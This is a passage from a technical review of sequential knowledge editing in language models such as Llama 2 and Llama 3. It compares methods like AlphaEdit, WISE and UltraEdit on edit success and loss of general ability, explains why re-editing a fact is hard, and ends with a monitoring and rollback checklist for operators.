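If an earlier input $x$ lies in the span of the stored directions, then $BB^Tx = x$ and $G_{\text{new}}\,x = 0$, so the new edit doesn't change the answer to that input. This is AlphaEdit's projection applied to a different set of keys. The stored set can only grow, and each addition leaves fewer directions for later edits.

After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2, KDE had 95% edit success, 86% generalisation and 94% locality, compared with 77%, 72% and 100% for WISE. WISE's edit success on its first 50 edits fell by 36% between edit 50 and edit 3,000. KDE also needed a change to its training to handle that many edits. Its training teaches it both to learn new facts and to recognise which questions concern an edit, and by 2,000 edits these goals interfered with each other. Dropping the second goal later in the sequence raised edit success from 70% to 93%.

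KDE has not been evaluated under the realistic test. This matters because KDE is built like WISE, which scored 80.2% under the customary test but 19.5% under the realistic one in the QAEdit sequence on Llama 2.

### General ability after many edits

In 2024, Li and colleagues concluded that most methods could make only a few dozen edits before a model's general ability suffered. The limit varied widely with the method and the model. PMET left Llama 2's MMLU score at 45.7% after 1,000 edits, but reduced Mistral's from 62.3% to zero within 20 edits. The knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues reduced Llama 2's score to zero within ten edits. Instruction-tuned models declined more slowly than base models, and with ROME, larger models declined more slowly than smaller ones.

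Some of these results conflict with other work. MEND left Llama 2's MMLU score intact after 1,000 edits here, but scored zero on everything in the QAEdit sequence. GRACE's score fell to zero after 100 edits, which is strange because the method leaves the original weights alone and had perfect locality on QAEdit. Differences in implementation probably matter as much as differences between methods. A flat curve can also mean that the edits had no effect, since the general benchmarks don't measure whether edits worked.

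Newer methods can make more edits before the model's performance declines. Fang and colleagues found no loss on six language tasks after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3. In a longer run by Suresh and Hariharan, scores on several of those tasks declined steadily after 5,000 to 7,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. UltraEdit had the best of these results, with near-perfect preservation after 20,000 edits, but on a different dataset.

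The reproduction also tested refusals with XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3's score held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. A single score can't show whether the model started answering dangerous requests or refusing harmless ones, which anyone deploying it would need to know.

Suresh and Hariharan also found that after only 2,000 edits, the usual scores were excellent but the generated text was incoherent. They traced part of the incoherence to the text-generation function in AlphaEdit's code, which handles prompts of unequal length badly. Replacing that function appeared to fix the output of the unedited models but not of the edited ones. They couldn't tell whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem.

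### Editing the same fact again

Facts such as the name of a president change repeatedly, so an editor has to be able to replace an earlier edit. Gu and colleagues tested this in their surface-compliance study with three rounds of edits to the same 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama 3. The first round inserted the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third put the correct ones back. After each round, the model had to choose between answers, and the table shows how often it chose the current target:

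| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The unedited model's 33.7% is the baseline for rounds 1 and 3 but not for round 2, because the target in round 2 is a false answer that the unedited model would presumably choose less often.

Gu and colleagues conclude that repeated edits leave residues that permanently make the memory harder to restore. AlphaEdit fell from 79.4% to 56.8% for the same target, which fits this conclusion, but the model had also received 3,000 edits by then instead of 1,000. A control with 2,000 edits to other facts in between would separate the two possible causes. However, when the prompt included a passage supporting the model's original answer, AlphaEdit did better in round 3 than in round 1 (13.5% against 5.9%).

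AlphaEdit's formula suggests a more specific cause. The term $\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$ protects the outputs of earlier edits, including the one the user now wants to replace. Let $s$ be the squared length of $Pk$, the part of the fact's key that lies in unused directions. In one layer, the first edit closes $s/(1+s)$ of the gap to its target. A second edit to the same fact closes only $s/(1+2s)$, which is always less than half, and a third closes $s/(1+3s)$. In the two-dimensional example, where $s = 1$, these fractions are a half, a third and a quarter.

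Editing several layers closes more of the gap, but each layer still has the handicap. If the handicap is the main cause, an editor could avoid it by removing a fact's old key from $K_pK_p^T$ before editing that fact again. The handicap can't explain the results for UltraEdit, which has no $K_pK_p^T$ term.

### What to monitor, and when to stop

The limits in these studies range from fewer than ten edits to more than 20,000, so an operator has to measure the limit for the model and method in use. The checks below should run after every batch, with free generation for all the questions:

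| Check | What it detects | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the newest batch | Edits that no longer take | Success falls clearly below that of the first few batches |
| Questions about the first batch, and a random sample of all edits since | Lost edits | Either score keeps falling for several batches |
| Facts that the original model knew and nobody edited | Damage to other knowledge | Wrong answers exceed a limit fixed in advance |
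| A general benchmark, with a count of invalid answers | Loss of general ability | The score drops by more than the sampling error |
| Dangerous and harmless requests, scored separately | Changed refusals | Either score changes noticeably |
| Ordinary writing prompts | Repetition, empty output | More than a few outputs are unreadable |
| The norm of each batch's weight change | Runaway growth | A change is several times larger than the early ones |

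The last check takes seconds and needs no test questions. It can't replace the others, because ROME had already lowered Llama 2's MMLU score by nearly 19 points when the matrix norm had risen by only 22%.

Rolling back is easy if the operator saves the edited matrices before each batch, and this takes little storage. One such matrix in Llama 2 7B has about 45 million weights, or 90 megabytes at 16 bits each. Restoring the last good copy is the right response when one batch causes a sudden drop in performance, and the operator can then split that batch to find the edit responsible. If performance declines slowly over many batches, going back one step only postpones the problem.

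In that case, it is better to return to the original model and insert all the facts again, using only the latest answer for each. This removes the accumulated damage and avoids editing any fact twice. Breadth-first fine-tuning suits this job better than MEMIT, which stayed below 30% on 1,000 QAEdit facts even in a single batch. The rebuilt model still needs the same locality checks. If it fails them too, the list is too long for weight editing, and the operator should move the facts to a retrieval system or include them in the next full training run.
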